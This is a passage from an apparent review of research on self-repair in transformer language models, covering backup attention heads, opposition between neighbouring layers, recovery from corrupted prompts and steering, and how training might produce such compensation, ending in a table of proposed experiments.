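Gong and colleagues describe the backups as "dormant" heads that wake up after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the later heads oppose the name movers all the time, and that an ablation only removes this opposition.

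On the first point, Gong and colleagues' own measurements support Ahmad and colleagues. Removing all eight backups from the intact model costs 0.30 of margin, about the same as removing the three name movers. If the backups were dormant, their removal should cost nothing. And when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers gradually, by scaling down their outputs, the backups responded gradually too:

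| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average margin lost by also ablating a backup | Size of the backups' output, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 1.038 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 1.077 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 1.114 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 1.150 |

Each step adds nearly the same amount, with no threshold below which the backup heads stay off. Their outputs grow by only 15 percent while their combined contribution to the margin triples, so most of the change must be in what the heads write rather than how much. This would be expected if they were shifting attention from other tokens to "Mary".

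Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit by varying the dose, the amount of an upstream signal left in place. They paired sentences that differ only in that the two names are swapped, and moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 from their values on one sentence (+1) through the midpoint (0) to their values on the other (−1). For seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers, the contribution to the margin rose linearly as the name movers' signal was withdrawn. A line fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two doses in between.

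These seven heads include a copy-suppression head, backups and a name mover. The copy-suppression head, L10H7, has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89 per unit of dose. The steepest backup, L11H2, has a slope of −0.13. L10H0, which Wang and colleagues class as a name mover, has a slope of −0.05, so one of the "primary" heads also reduces its output in response to the other two. The difference between a name mover and a backup seems to be one of degree and of position in the network.

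The inhibition account also predicts a straight line, within limits. In the example with fourteen other tokens, removing half of the inhibition raises the attention on "Mary" from 35 to 59 percent, and removing the rest raises it to 80, so the three points would lie almost on a straight line. The softmax gives switch-like behaviour only if the scores are much further apart.

Neither experiment completely rules out switching, because both report averages over many prompts. If a head switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, the average would still rise smoothly, and it would rise in a straight line if the thresholds were evenly spread. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the results at doses between the fitted points show a smooth response, but not necessarily a linear one.

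The two papers also disagree about particular heads. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the seven heads that follow the line. The intervention cannot reach L9H0 and L9H7, and the other two, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly respond to it. Gong and colleagues chose L10H6 to illustrate a dormant backup, with a contribution that triples after the ablation. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, its slope is −0.012, within two standard errors of zero.

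The third name mover, L10H0, can't explain this. Gong and colleagues removed it as well, but it is in the same layer as L10H6 and so can't influence that head. The type of intervention might explain the difference. Moving a name mover's output between its values for "Mary" and "John" changes the information about which name it copied, but preserves anything it writes regardless of the name. Zero-ablating the head removes both. If name movers write a general signal that some name has been copied, and L10H6 responds to that signal, L10H6's contribution would stay flat at every dose and jump after a zero ablation.

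L10H6's flat response would make it the best candidate for a head that responds to Rushing and Nanda's "task complete" signal rather than to a particular name. But no one has tested this, and the flat response may not be reliable. When Ahmad and colleagues ran their analysis with a different reference value, all ten heads, including L10H6, passed their test for a reliable, roughly straight response.

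## Later layers that revise earlier ones without any ablation

Models are trained with all their heads intact, so training does not directly reward a response to ablation. It can, however, reward later layers for improving on what earlier layers wrote. If later layers do this in every run, an ablation may simply give them more to correct. Self-repair would then be a by-product of this learned correction.

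### The residual stream as a draft answer

Researchers call this idea the iterative inference hypothesis. It goes back to work on residual image networks by Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018). Brothers, Mannering and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, write a transformer as a repeated update:

$$r_{i+1} = r_i + L_{i+1}(r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, and $L_{i+1}(r_i)$ is what the next layer adds. The stream keeps the same coordinates throughout, so applying the unembedding after any layer gives a provisional prediction. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer's addition brings this prediction closer to the true next token.

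Suppose that a number $x$ measures the support for "Mary" in the stream, that the right amount is 10, and that each layer adds half of the remaining difference:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - x_i)$$

Starting from 0, four layers add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which makes 9.375. If a researcher removes one layer, the other three reach 8.75, whichever layer it was:

| Layer removed | Its direct effect | Loss in the final value | Share of the direct effect restored |
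|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.625 | 88% |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.625 | 75% |
| Third | 1.25 | 0.625 | 50% |
| Fourth | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0% |

Removing the first layer does little damage because the second layer then starts from 0 and adds the 5 itself. No layer detects that another is missing. Each applies its usual rule, which gives the same result whether an ablation or a difficult sentence left the gap. The direct effects in the table differ by a factor of eight while the damage is constant. This is an extreme version of the weak link between direct effect and damage that McGrath and colleagues found at most depths in Chinchilla.

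The example assumes that every layer has access to the right amount, 10. A real layer has to get this information from the text through a path that the ablation leaves intact, as the backup heads do when they attend to "Mary". If the removed component was supplying that information, later layers can't compensate for its removal.

The same rule also produces cancelling. If the first layer overshot and wrote 12, the second would write −1. The second layer could therefore cancel part of the first layer's output on one sentence and act as a backup on another, depending on whether that output is above or below 10.

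### Evidence that layers refine a draft

*Is One Layer Enough?* lists self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference, so using iterative inference to explain self-repair is circular unless there is other evidence for iterative inference.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The additions pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time, while random vectors would do so about half the time. To a first approximation, nearly every addition lowers the loss. They also trained a small translator for each layer of Pythia-12B to turn the stream into a prediction, and recorded the depth at which the prediction settled. It tended to settle later on examples that the model had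 taken longer to learn. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

These results fit iterative inference, in which layers revise a draft prediction and harder examples need more revision. They would also fit a network where each layer does a separate job, since training should produce layers that lower the loss in either case. Iterative inference differs in predicting that a layer writes less when earlier layers have already done the work.

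The self-repressing heads that Rushing and Nanda found, such as L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, are a more direct test of this because they contribute less after reading their own output. The rule above predicts this, since a layer that adds 5 to a draft of 0 adds only 2.5 when the draft is already 5. But the rule doesn't account for the heads that contributed more. Heads also read a normalised stream, so adding a head's output to its own input can shrink everything else it reads if the added vector is large, and this alone might weaken its response.

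The evidence against the hypothesis comes mostly from heads that later layers don't seem to replace. Besides induction and previous-token heads, Rushing and Nanda point to the S-inhibition heads, whose job they think may be too complex or resource-intensive for several layers to repeat. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can always say that an unrepaired head does non-iterative work.

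### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues looked for revision in undamaged runs by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Each layer's vector combines its attention and MLP outputs. For each token, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of layers. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. If layers only added information, the cosines should be around zero or positive.

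The cosines between the vectors written by different layers were averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia-based documents. Layers further apart wrote unrelated or mildly similar vectors, as expected, but neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and the lowest value was about −0.4. This pattern appeared in five of the seven open model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mainly in the first two thirds of the layers.

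If two neighbouring layers each write a vector of length 10 and the cosine between the vectors is −0.2, the second layer removes 2 of the 10 units written by the first. At −0.4 it removes 4. Most of the second layer's output still points in other directions, so that layer does more than cancel the first.

A cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has a stream of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine of two random vectors typically differs from zero by 0.016. Real layers use far fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' outputs at different tokens. Those cosines averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is about six standard deviations away.

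Most of the opposition comes from MLP layers, whose outputs oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous layer's MLP output. Attention layers tend to reinforce one another. The amount of opposition also varies by token. In text that Llama generated, Patrawala and colleagues counted the neighbouring pairs of outputs with a cosine below −0.1. The token "202", which often begins a year, averaged 16.7 such pairs, a line break 12.4 and "sustainability" 7.6. The beginning-of-text marker had none. The count also rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction is related to how much a token's meaning depends on its context.

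Training produces the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints from each of three OLMo models. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition at 5 percent of training. By 21 percent, after about half a trillion tokens, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it strengthened and spread for the rest of training. It also developed gradually in the other two models. This supports the error-correction reading's claim about training, since the opposition arises in ordinary pretraining and persists, but it doesn't establish what the opposition is for.

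### Scaling or removing the earlier layer's output

Two neighbouring layers could write opposed vectors because both respond to something earlier, not because the second reacts to the first. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by changing how much of one layer's output the next layer received, from none to double the normal amount. The opposition grew almost linearly with the amount. When they removed the output altogether, the cosine between the two layers' vectors became positive, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction it would otherwise have opposed. This reversal was strongest in the earlier layers.

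A simple linear rule gives the same pattern. Suppose that the first layer writes an amount $a$ in some direction, normally 1, and that the second layer writes $0.3 - 0.5a$ in the same direction:

| | First layer | Second layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output removed | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Normal run | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Output doubled | 2 | −0.7 | 1.3 |

Removing the first layer's output lowers the sum by 0.5 instead of 1, because the second layer makes up the other 0.5. It stops subtracting 0.2 and starts adding 0.3. A layer that could only erase would make up just the 0.2. The second layer follows one rule that trims an excess and fills a shortfall, like the layers in the draft-answer example.

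It is less clear what the 0.3 represents. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, it would reflect an estimate of the right answer, so it would change with the sentence as the answer does. But two neighbouring layers read nearly the same stream, and the second might write some of the same content as the first by default, with a general damping on top. Either would produce the same straight line. Patrawala and colleagues are also cautious about the reversal, noting that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state it never encounters in training, and that the compensation may come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the opposition they describe.

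They also measure only the next layer. They report the direction of its response but not how much of the lost signal it restores in the final logits, so the result can't be compared with the 70 percent from Chinchilla.

### Which parts of the output the next layer removes

To find out whether the next layer weakens everything equally, Patrawala and colleagues used its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. They symmetrised this matrix, which keeps only the layer's tendency to push with or against a change along the change's own direction. Each eigenvector is then a direction in the stream, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the response. A small added signal $\Delta$ becomes

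$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\Delta$$

The next layer removes the signal completely if $\lambda$ is −1, leaves it unchanged if $\lambda$ is 0, and increases it by half if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

For 50 pairs of opposed layers, Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 directions in which the first layer's output was strongest. The eigenvalues formed two groups, one near −1 and one near 0.5. For 50 pairs without opposition, they clustered around 0. So in an opposed pair, the next layer removes some parts of the previous output almost entirely and amplifies others, rather than scaling all of it down.

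An eigenvalue of −1 also implies complete compensation for small changes. If a researcher removes a little of the signal in such a direction, the next layer writes that much more and the sum stays the same. This is self-repair without any response specific to damage, because the same slope applies in the ordinary run and the ablated one. But it holds only for small changes, and an ablation removes the layer's whole output. Patrawala and colleagues found that the linear approximation had an error of about 5 percent for changes up to a tenth of that output. The fifty directions also account for only a little over 15 percent of the variance in the first layer's output, so the analysis leaves out most of it.

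### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with access to more context, removes the unsuitable ones. They call this "propose-and-reject". In their example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" in "1,808,202", and the next would remove those that don't fit the rest of the number.

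They state that they did not test this. Their results are consistent with it, since the removal is selective and more common in long contexts, but no experiment identifies a feature that is wrong for its sentence and then shows the next layer removing it. The clusters near −1 and 0.5 show only that the next layer treats some directions differently from others. A removed direction could be a wrong guess, or hold information that only the next layer needs and that would clutter the stream afterwards.

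Patrawala and colleagues consider another explanation in which no features are wrong. Attention and MLP layers read a normalised stream, so their input doesn't reveal the stream's length, and a contribution that is too small would have little effect on a long stream. Layers might therefore write too much, with the next layer trimming the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation. Gemma 2 also normalises what each attention and MLP layer writes, which should make the stream's length more predictable, and OLMo 2 changes where the normalisation takes place, yet both show the opposition strongly. Trimming alone also wouldn't explain why the next layer amplifies some directions.

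About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, which suggests a broader kind of damping, in which the next layer counteracts changes in most directions at least slightly. This could explain why the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured wasn't specific to the token being processed. General damping would cancel part of any change, regardless of whether the change suits the context. The layer might still reject changes selectively in directions with eigenvalues near −1, but showing this would require evidence that the same feature survives in one context and disappears in another.

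### The pattern is missing from GPT-2

The two families whose neighbouring layers don't systematically oppose each other are GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because both use dropout. Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2, which is also the model that contains the name movers, backup heads and copy-suppression head L10H7. The opposition therefore can't be necessary for self-repair or explain the best-studied cases.

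The depth doesn't match well either. Rushing and Nanda saw self-repair mostly in the later layers, while the opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Part of this mismatch may come from the measurements, since Rushing and Nanda define self-repair by direct effects on the logits, and early layers have few of those. Still, the opposition Patrawala and colleagues measured occurs on nearly every token in an undamaged run, and nobody has shown that it accounts for how the logits recover after a head is removed.

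GPT-2 also revises its earlier predictions in ordinary runs, but it does so through a single specialised head, L10H7, rather than through neighbouring layers opposing each other. Correction without ablation is therefore common, though it probably takes different forms in different models.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Recovery from a corrupted input could also be evidence of error correction. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers, one with four layers and one with ten, to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then blanked out between 10 and 90 percent of the numbers in new sequences, or replaced them with other numbers, and checked whether the models still predicted the correct next number.

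The ten-layer model still got half of the sequences right with 40 percent of the numbers corrupted. No training example was corrupted, so training never directly rewarded recovery. But the sequences are highly redundant. If a constant step separates the numbers, a few intact ones determine the rest, so a model that uses many positions will often succeed without detecting or restoring the corrupted ones. This resembles additive voting between components, except that here the redundancy is in the text.

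To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a corrupted sequence and replaced the activations at some positions with those from the intact sequence. In the first layer, replacing a corrupted position changed the logit of the right answer about twenty times as much as replacing an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing the intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from replacing the final position, where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in five pretrained language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

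They describe this as a two-phase process of restoration, but much of it would occur even in a network that restored nothing. At the start, only the corrupted positions differ from the intact run, so a replacement can have much effect only there. At the end, the model reads its answer from the last position, so any difference that still affects the answer must be there. The shift from the corrupted positions to the last one mainly reflects how attention moves information through a transformer.

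Their comparison of recoveries and failures is more informative. They moved the final position's hidden state in steps from its intact value to its corrupted value, and compared the resulting change in the logit with the change the gradient predicted. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close for all examples. At the full distance, its error was about eight times larger for failures than for recoveries. A substitute that switched on when information was missing should make the response to corruption less linear, but the response was closer to linear in the recoveries. The test doesn't rule out a switch earlier in the network, because it starts from a state that earlier layers have already processed.

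In the pretrained models, Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences. A simple classifier applied to the models' hidden states could tell corrupted prompts from intact ones almost perfectly, even in the earliest layers, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.96 to 1.00. A classifier predicting from the first layer whether the model would fail to answer correctly scored only about 0.78. Information about the damage is therefore present from the start, as the error-correction reading requires, but the classifier's success doesn't mean that later layers use it. The models also often failed on prompts whose corruption was easy to detect, so having the information doesn't guarantee recovery.

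After further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, the small ten-layer model reached 50 percent accuracy with up to 90 percent of the numbers corrupted. Before, it reached that accuracy with only up to 40 percent corrupted. Its accuracy on intact sequences fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. Ordinary training therefore produced much less recovery than the same network could learn from training on corrupted sequences.

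### Recovery from steering

Corrupting a prompt leaves the model's internal computation intact, so it can't show whether a model detects an internal error. Activation steering comes closer to such a test, because a researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run, usually to push the model towards a topic or behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that opposition between layers might be one reason steering often needs very large vectors, since the opposition weakens once a layer's output is more than two or three times its normal size.

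McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a more visible kind of resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding a vector for an unrelated topic at every token. In one run, with the vector active throughout, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better answer.

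McKenzie and colleagues used a second model to judge the responses. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 control runs without steering. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they exclude cases where a model drifted back to the topic without comment.

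These restarts may not require the model to detect an internal error, because a control experiment shows that off-topic text is enough to cause them. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered responses and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model, and about 95 percent of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. A steered model also reads its own off-topic text, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next run. A single forward pass has no such feedback loop, so the restarts provide no evidence that a layer can detect a missing head within one pass.

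Steering also continues after the restart, so the model has to stay on topic despite it. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the on-topic text alone explains this on 447 successful restarts. With steering and no preceding text, the model's continuation scored 8.7 for relevance. After an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text, it scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

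McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest might come from the wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or from the model using the steering vector as information about what to suppress. Selection may also contribute, because the restart had already succeeded in all 447 cases, while the continuations in the other two conditions were new attempts that could fail.

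McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features that differ in activity between on-topic and off-topic responses. Switching these features off reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not. About half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text and half on on-topic text, so they don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit. If the model uses the steering vector itself, that would be the closest to detecting an internal error, but none of their experiments isolates this possibility.

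## What in training could produce compensation

As far as anyone has reported, nobody steered Llama-3.3-70B during its training, so its resistance to steering must come from something it learned for other reasons. Compensation for a missing head raises the same problem. If it is learned error correction, we need to explain what training rewarded, and the main argument against that reading is that ordinary training never rewards a response to ablation.

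### The loss covers only the intact network

Without dropout, training computes the loss only on the intact network. Two networks that make the same predictions on all the training text therefore have the same loss, even if they behave very differently when a researcher deletes a head.

In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, suppose that $x$ copies $u$ correctly on every training example and that $u$ is the correct output. Here are three rules that the later component $f$ might follow, with $u = 1$:

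| Rule for $f$ | Output in ordinary runs | Output after setting $x$ to 0 | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f = u - x$ | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| $f = x - u$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The second rule repairs the damage completely and the third doubles it, but all three have zero training loss. If a trained network follows the second rule, something other than robustness must have favoured it.

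*Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) shows the same separation in a simpler kind of network, a grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves until they form a picture. Thirty models, trained in three ways, all drew their pictures well enough after 96 steps. By step 4,096, eight of the ten models trained only to grow a picture had drifted away from it, while all twenty trained on already formed pictures had kept theirs. Ten of those twenty had also trained on pictures with circular holes, which added a separate recovery behaviour.

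But $x$ doesn't copy $u$ correctly on every ordinary input. Heads miss names in unusual positions or attend to the wrong word. Suppose $x$ writes 0 instead of 1 on a tenth of the training examples. With squared error, the average loss is 0.1 for $f = 0$, 0 for $f = u - x$ and 0.4 for $f = x - u$. Training now favours $f = u - x$, which repairs the error, and a researcher who later ablates $x$ will see the same repair. This argument is correct, but it only shows that the response must have been useful on ordinary text.

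This reply is limited because heads ordinarily fail on particular kinds of sentence, so $f$ could learn to recognise those sentences and supply $u$ there without reading $x$. That rule also has zero loss, but it would not compensate when a researcher ablates $x$ on an easy sentence. The backup heads in GPT-2 small don't follow this rule. They attend more to "Mary" on the same sentence once the name movers are ablated, so they must be reading something the name movers write.

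### Dropout

Dropout removes the objection because it makes the training loss an average over many damaged networks. Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause of the backup heads, but added that finding the origin would take more work. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025).

Standard dropout is a poor match for the ablation, though, because it zeroes scattered activations rather than whole heads. Many transformers also apply dropout to attention weights, which is closer to ablating a head. At a rate of 0.1, a name mover would lose its attention to "Mary" one time in ten, but all three name movers would lose it together only one time in a thousand.

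The backups also don't look like purpose-built spares. Wang and colleagues found that, before the knockout, four of the eight heads closely resembled name movers and two copied both names equally. One mostly copied the first "John", and another seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, which on this task means the second "John". So at least four of the eight did things that a substitute for a name mover wouldn't need to do.

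Dropout isn't necessary for compensation, since Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates. McGrath and colleagues also rule out stochastic depth and layer dropout, which delete whole layers at random. But dropout may still have strengthened compensation in GPT-2.

An informal test on GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout, suggests that compensation may still occur without it, though to a lesser extent. The tester gave the model ten random tokens twice in a row and found four heads in layer 6 that attend to the token to copy next. Removing one of them, 6.1, raised the loss, while removing the other three lowered it. With 6.1 already gone, removing the other three raised the loss.

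This is weak evidence because it covers one model on one artificial task, with no copy of GPT-Neo trained with dropout for comparison. The four heads are also in the same layer, so the other three can't respond when head 6.1 is removed. Only later layers can respond, by using the other three heads' unchanged outputs differently.

A proper test would train matched models with and without dropout and measure self-repair in both, but no one seems to have published one. In one of the nearest studies, Liu and colleagues trained matched BERT models (a type of model that fills in missing words) at several dropout rates, then tried to overwrite facts in them with an editing method called MEND. Edits succeeded somewhat more often in the models trained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout leaves several independent copies of each fact, so changing one copy isn't enough. However, a second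 editing method showed no difference, and they didn't ablate anything.

*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on robustness. It reports more than 2,400 runs that trained language models with and without layer dropout. When layers were skipped in the finished models, the loss jumped immediately in those trained without dropout and rose gradually in those trained with it. The average dropout rate during training predicted how well a model tolerated skipped layers.

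The robustness was specific to the kind of damage seen in training. Models that had trained with every other layer at risk coped well with skipped middle layers but gained nothing when the computation stopped early. Robustness also required little sacrifice in performance. One schedule, which faded to no dropout by the end of training, saved a tenth of the training computation and raised the loss of a 906-million-parameter model by only 0.10 percent. Models trained with such fading schedules still coped much better with an early stop than models trained without dropout. So ordinary training fails to produce this robustness because it does little to encourage it, not because robustness would require much more computation or a much higher loss.

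These results measure the loss, so they can't show whether later layers respond to a missing component or depend less on their neighbours. They also don't conflict with compensation in Chinchilla, since a model can restore most of a lost logit and still predict noticeably worse.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that training with randomly deleted layers makes these networks resilient to skipped layers. But the residual networks that Veit, Wilber and Belongie studied in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) tolerated losing a layer without any such training. More training data can also make damaged networks perform worse. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) found this at some combinations of training and testing dropout rates in small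 networks that classify handwritten digits.

### Components that break during training

McGrath and colleagues suggest that even without deliberate dropout, a network could go through a kind of "natural dropout" if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component. Robustness to failing layers would then help during training, and the finished model would merely keep the ability. They stress that this is conjecture.

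Damage from training updates does not easily explain compensation. Suppose an update damages a name mover. The next loss is computed on the damaged network, so the gradient strengthens whatever can supply "Mary", including the damaged head itself. This trains other heads to cover the gap now, but not to be ready before the damage or to hold back once the name mover recovers. A head would learn to respond conditionally only if such damage kept recurring, or if the name mover also failed on ordinary sentences. In the second case, those ordinary failures could train the response without any damage from updates.

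How often components break in ordinary training is unknown. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports evidence that the relative importance of attention heads settles early in training. This doesn't suggest that heads keep taking over the functions of broken ones, though short failures between measurements could have gone unnoticed. Elhoushi and colleagues' result with fading schedules slightly supports the conjecture, since it shows that damage mostly confined to the earlier part of training can have a lasting effect.

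*All is Not Lost* (2025) comes closest to real breakage. It trained a 500-million-parameter model while blocks of layers failed with a probability of 16 percent, and rebuilt each lost block from its neighbours, for example by averaging them. The aim was to rescue the training run, so the paper doesn't test whether the model learned to compensate because of the failures. The method also rests on the assumption that neighbouring layers can already do each other's work.

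### Layers that learn at the same time

Overlap between components needs no breakage at all. Suppose two components add $w_1$ and $w_2$ to a score that should be 1, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$$

The gradient is $-(1 - w_1 - w_2)$ for both weights, because both respond to the same remaining error. If they start at 0, they grow together and stop at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.1 and 0, they stop at 0.55 and 0.45. The components share the job because they learned together. This loss doesn't favour sharing, since weights of 1 and 0 would do equally well.

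Dropout also leads to sharing here, but for a different reason. If training drops each component a tenth of the time and scales up the rest to keep the average the same, the expected squared error gains an extra term, $0.11(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. This is 0.11 for weights of 1 and 0 but 0.056 for two weights of 0.5. Dropout would therefore push a network that started with one component doing everything towards sharing, whereas the same network trained without dropout would not change.

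If components only share the work, their contributions add up, and there is no self-repair unless something like the final normalisation rescales the sum. For a later component to learn to respond, the earlier component's contribution must also vary, as it does across ordinary text. If the earlier component provides between 0.6 and 1 of the support for the answer, depending on the sentence, the later one can learn to supply the rest. It then follows the rule $f = u - x$, where $x$ is the earlier component's contribution and $u$ is the total support needed. An ablation sets $x$ to 0, which is outside the range covered in training, but if the rule still holds there, the later component supplies the whole answer. If the rule holds only partly, compensation is incomplete, as it was in Chinchilla. The rule also fits the smooth, proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured. This is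 probably the simplest explanation available, because it provides a mechanism for the reply about ordinary failures and doesn't need any selection for robustness.

There is limited direct evidence that joint training causes units to overlap. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) analyses small networks and finds that without dropout, two hidden units learn similar noisy components because they train on the same examples. Dropout reduces the similarity. These results support the claim, but the overlap is in the noise the units fit, which makes the network worse.

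Training data also affects how much a transformer's layers overlap. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared a six-layer BERT trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data. Attention patterns in different layers were more alike in the Wikipedia model, even when both models were reading random data. Joint training can't explain such differences between models, because it is the same in any transformer.

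*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* comes closest to a controlled experiment on compensation. It trained toy models on data with either a hierarchical or a flat hidden structure. Compensation between heads appeared only with the hierarchical data, and the two conditions differed by 1.8 standard deviations at the end of training. Compensation between whole layers was weaker, and the difference between conditions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

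The paper calls hierarchy absolutely necessary for the effect, but it tested only two kinds of synthetic data, which can't establish this. Its other measurement is some evidence against the simplest version of joint fitting. Compensation rose at about the time the gradients of some heads became much less alike, so it appeared as heads began to learn different things. But the gradients also diverged with flat data, and no compensation followed.

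Architecture matters too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two 80-layer models on the same 250 billion tokens, one normalising before each layer and the other after it, which is the older style. It then removed one layer at a time. Removing a shallow layer did more damage in the model that normalises after each layer, so its early layers overlapped less. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised MLPs, called experts, and removed up to seven of the eight in use. Through layer 9, the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, while at layer 15, removing two experts raised it by 0.155. With only three architectures to compare, the paper couldn't attribute that pattern to any one feature of training or design.

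Overlap and response may also develop separately. Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs into parts, including one for writing the same content (co-writing) and one for the next layer's damping of the previous layer's output. In OLMo-1B, co-writing stayed roughly flat over training, while damping grew and overtook it between 64 and 129 billion tokens. This is consistent with layers overlapping from early on and learning to respond to one another later, although damping that isn't specific to a token may have little to do with correcting errors.

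### Superposition

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as an alternative explanation but don't develop it. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and writing one feature partly writes others.

One way training could produce self-repair is by teaching later components to cancel the side effects of earlier ones. Suppose a head writes a feature that has nothing to do with names, but whose direction overlaps with the one for "Mary" and raises that logit by 1. Training would favour a later component that lowers "Mary" by 1 whenever the feature is present. Ablating the head would then remove both effects and leave the logit unchanged, which is complete anti-erasure.

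This would explain why many neurons cancel less after ablation and why they vary from prompt to prompt, and the cancelling is useful in every ordinary run. But this explanation doesn't cover heads that start copying "Mary" when the name movers are gone. Superposition might also spread one job over many heads, but their outputs would again just add together, and some further step would be needed for the remaining heads to respond to the ablation. No experiment seems to have varied the amount of superposition and measured compensation.

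### Following the heads through training

Under joint fitting, backup heads should develop alongside the name movers, whereas under natural dropout they should strengthen after components fail. No published study appears to track backup heads across training checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin did this for copying and suppression, and one of their controls shows that how far a job is concentrated in particular heads can vary widely between training runs. In the public Pythia-160M, neutralising the copying heads they had selected improved the margin by 1.092, while neutralising any of 200 comparison sets of similar heads changed it by at most 0.056. In a 160M model from a separate training run, the improvement was 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best comparison set. Any study of backup heads over training would face the same variation, so a difference between one model trained with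 dropout and one trained without it might have nothing to do with dropout.

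## Experiments that would separate the two readings

The table below lists seven tests that could help decide between the two readings, with the results expected under four hypotheses. Two of these, voting with saturation and released suppression, are versions of the redundancy reading. The other two, a detector of missing signal and general refinement of a draft answer, are versions of the error-correction reading. One of the tests, training several matched models, would show how much of an observed difference comes from chance.

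| Test | Voting with saturation | Released suppression | Detector of missing signal | General refinement | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response curve for each prompt | Later component's output stays flat | Smooth rise as the signal falls | Flat, then a jump | Smooth rise as the signal falls | Only on averages over prompts |
| 2. Oversupply | Flat | Pushes the answer down | No response | Pushes the answer down | On whole layers and a few heads |
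| 3. Missing content restored by another route | Flat | Suppression returns if the component reads the content | Switches off | Switches off | No (proposal) |
| 4. Naturally silent components | Same output as usual | Relaxes, as after an ablation | Switches on | Writes more | No (proposal) |
| 5. Compensator removed from the intact model | Small loss on every prompt | Answer's logit rises (suppressor) or dips (inhibited backup) | Loss only where the earlier component failed | Loss wherever the draft fell short | Yes, but only as an average |
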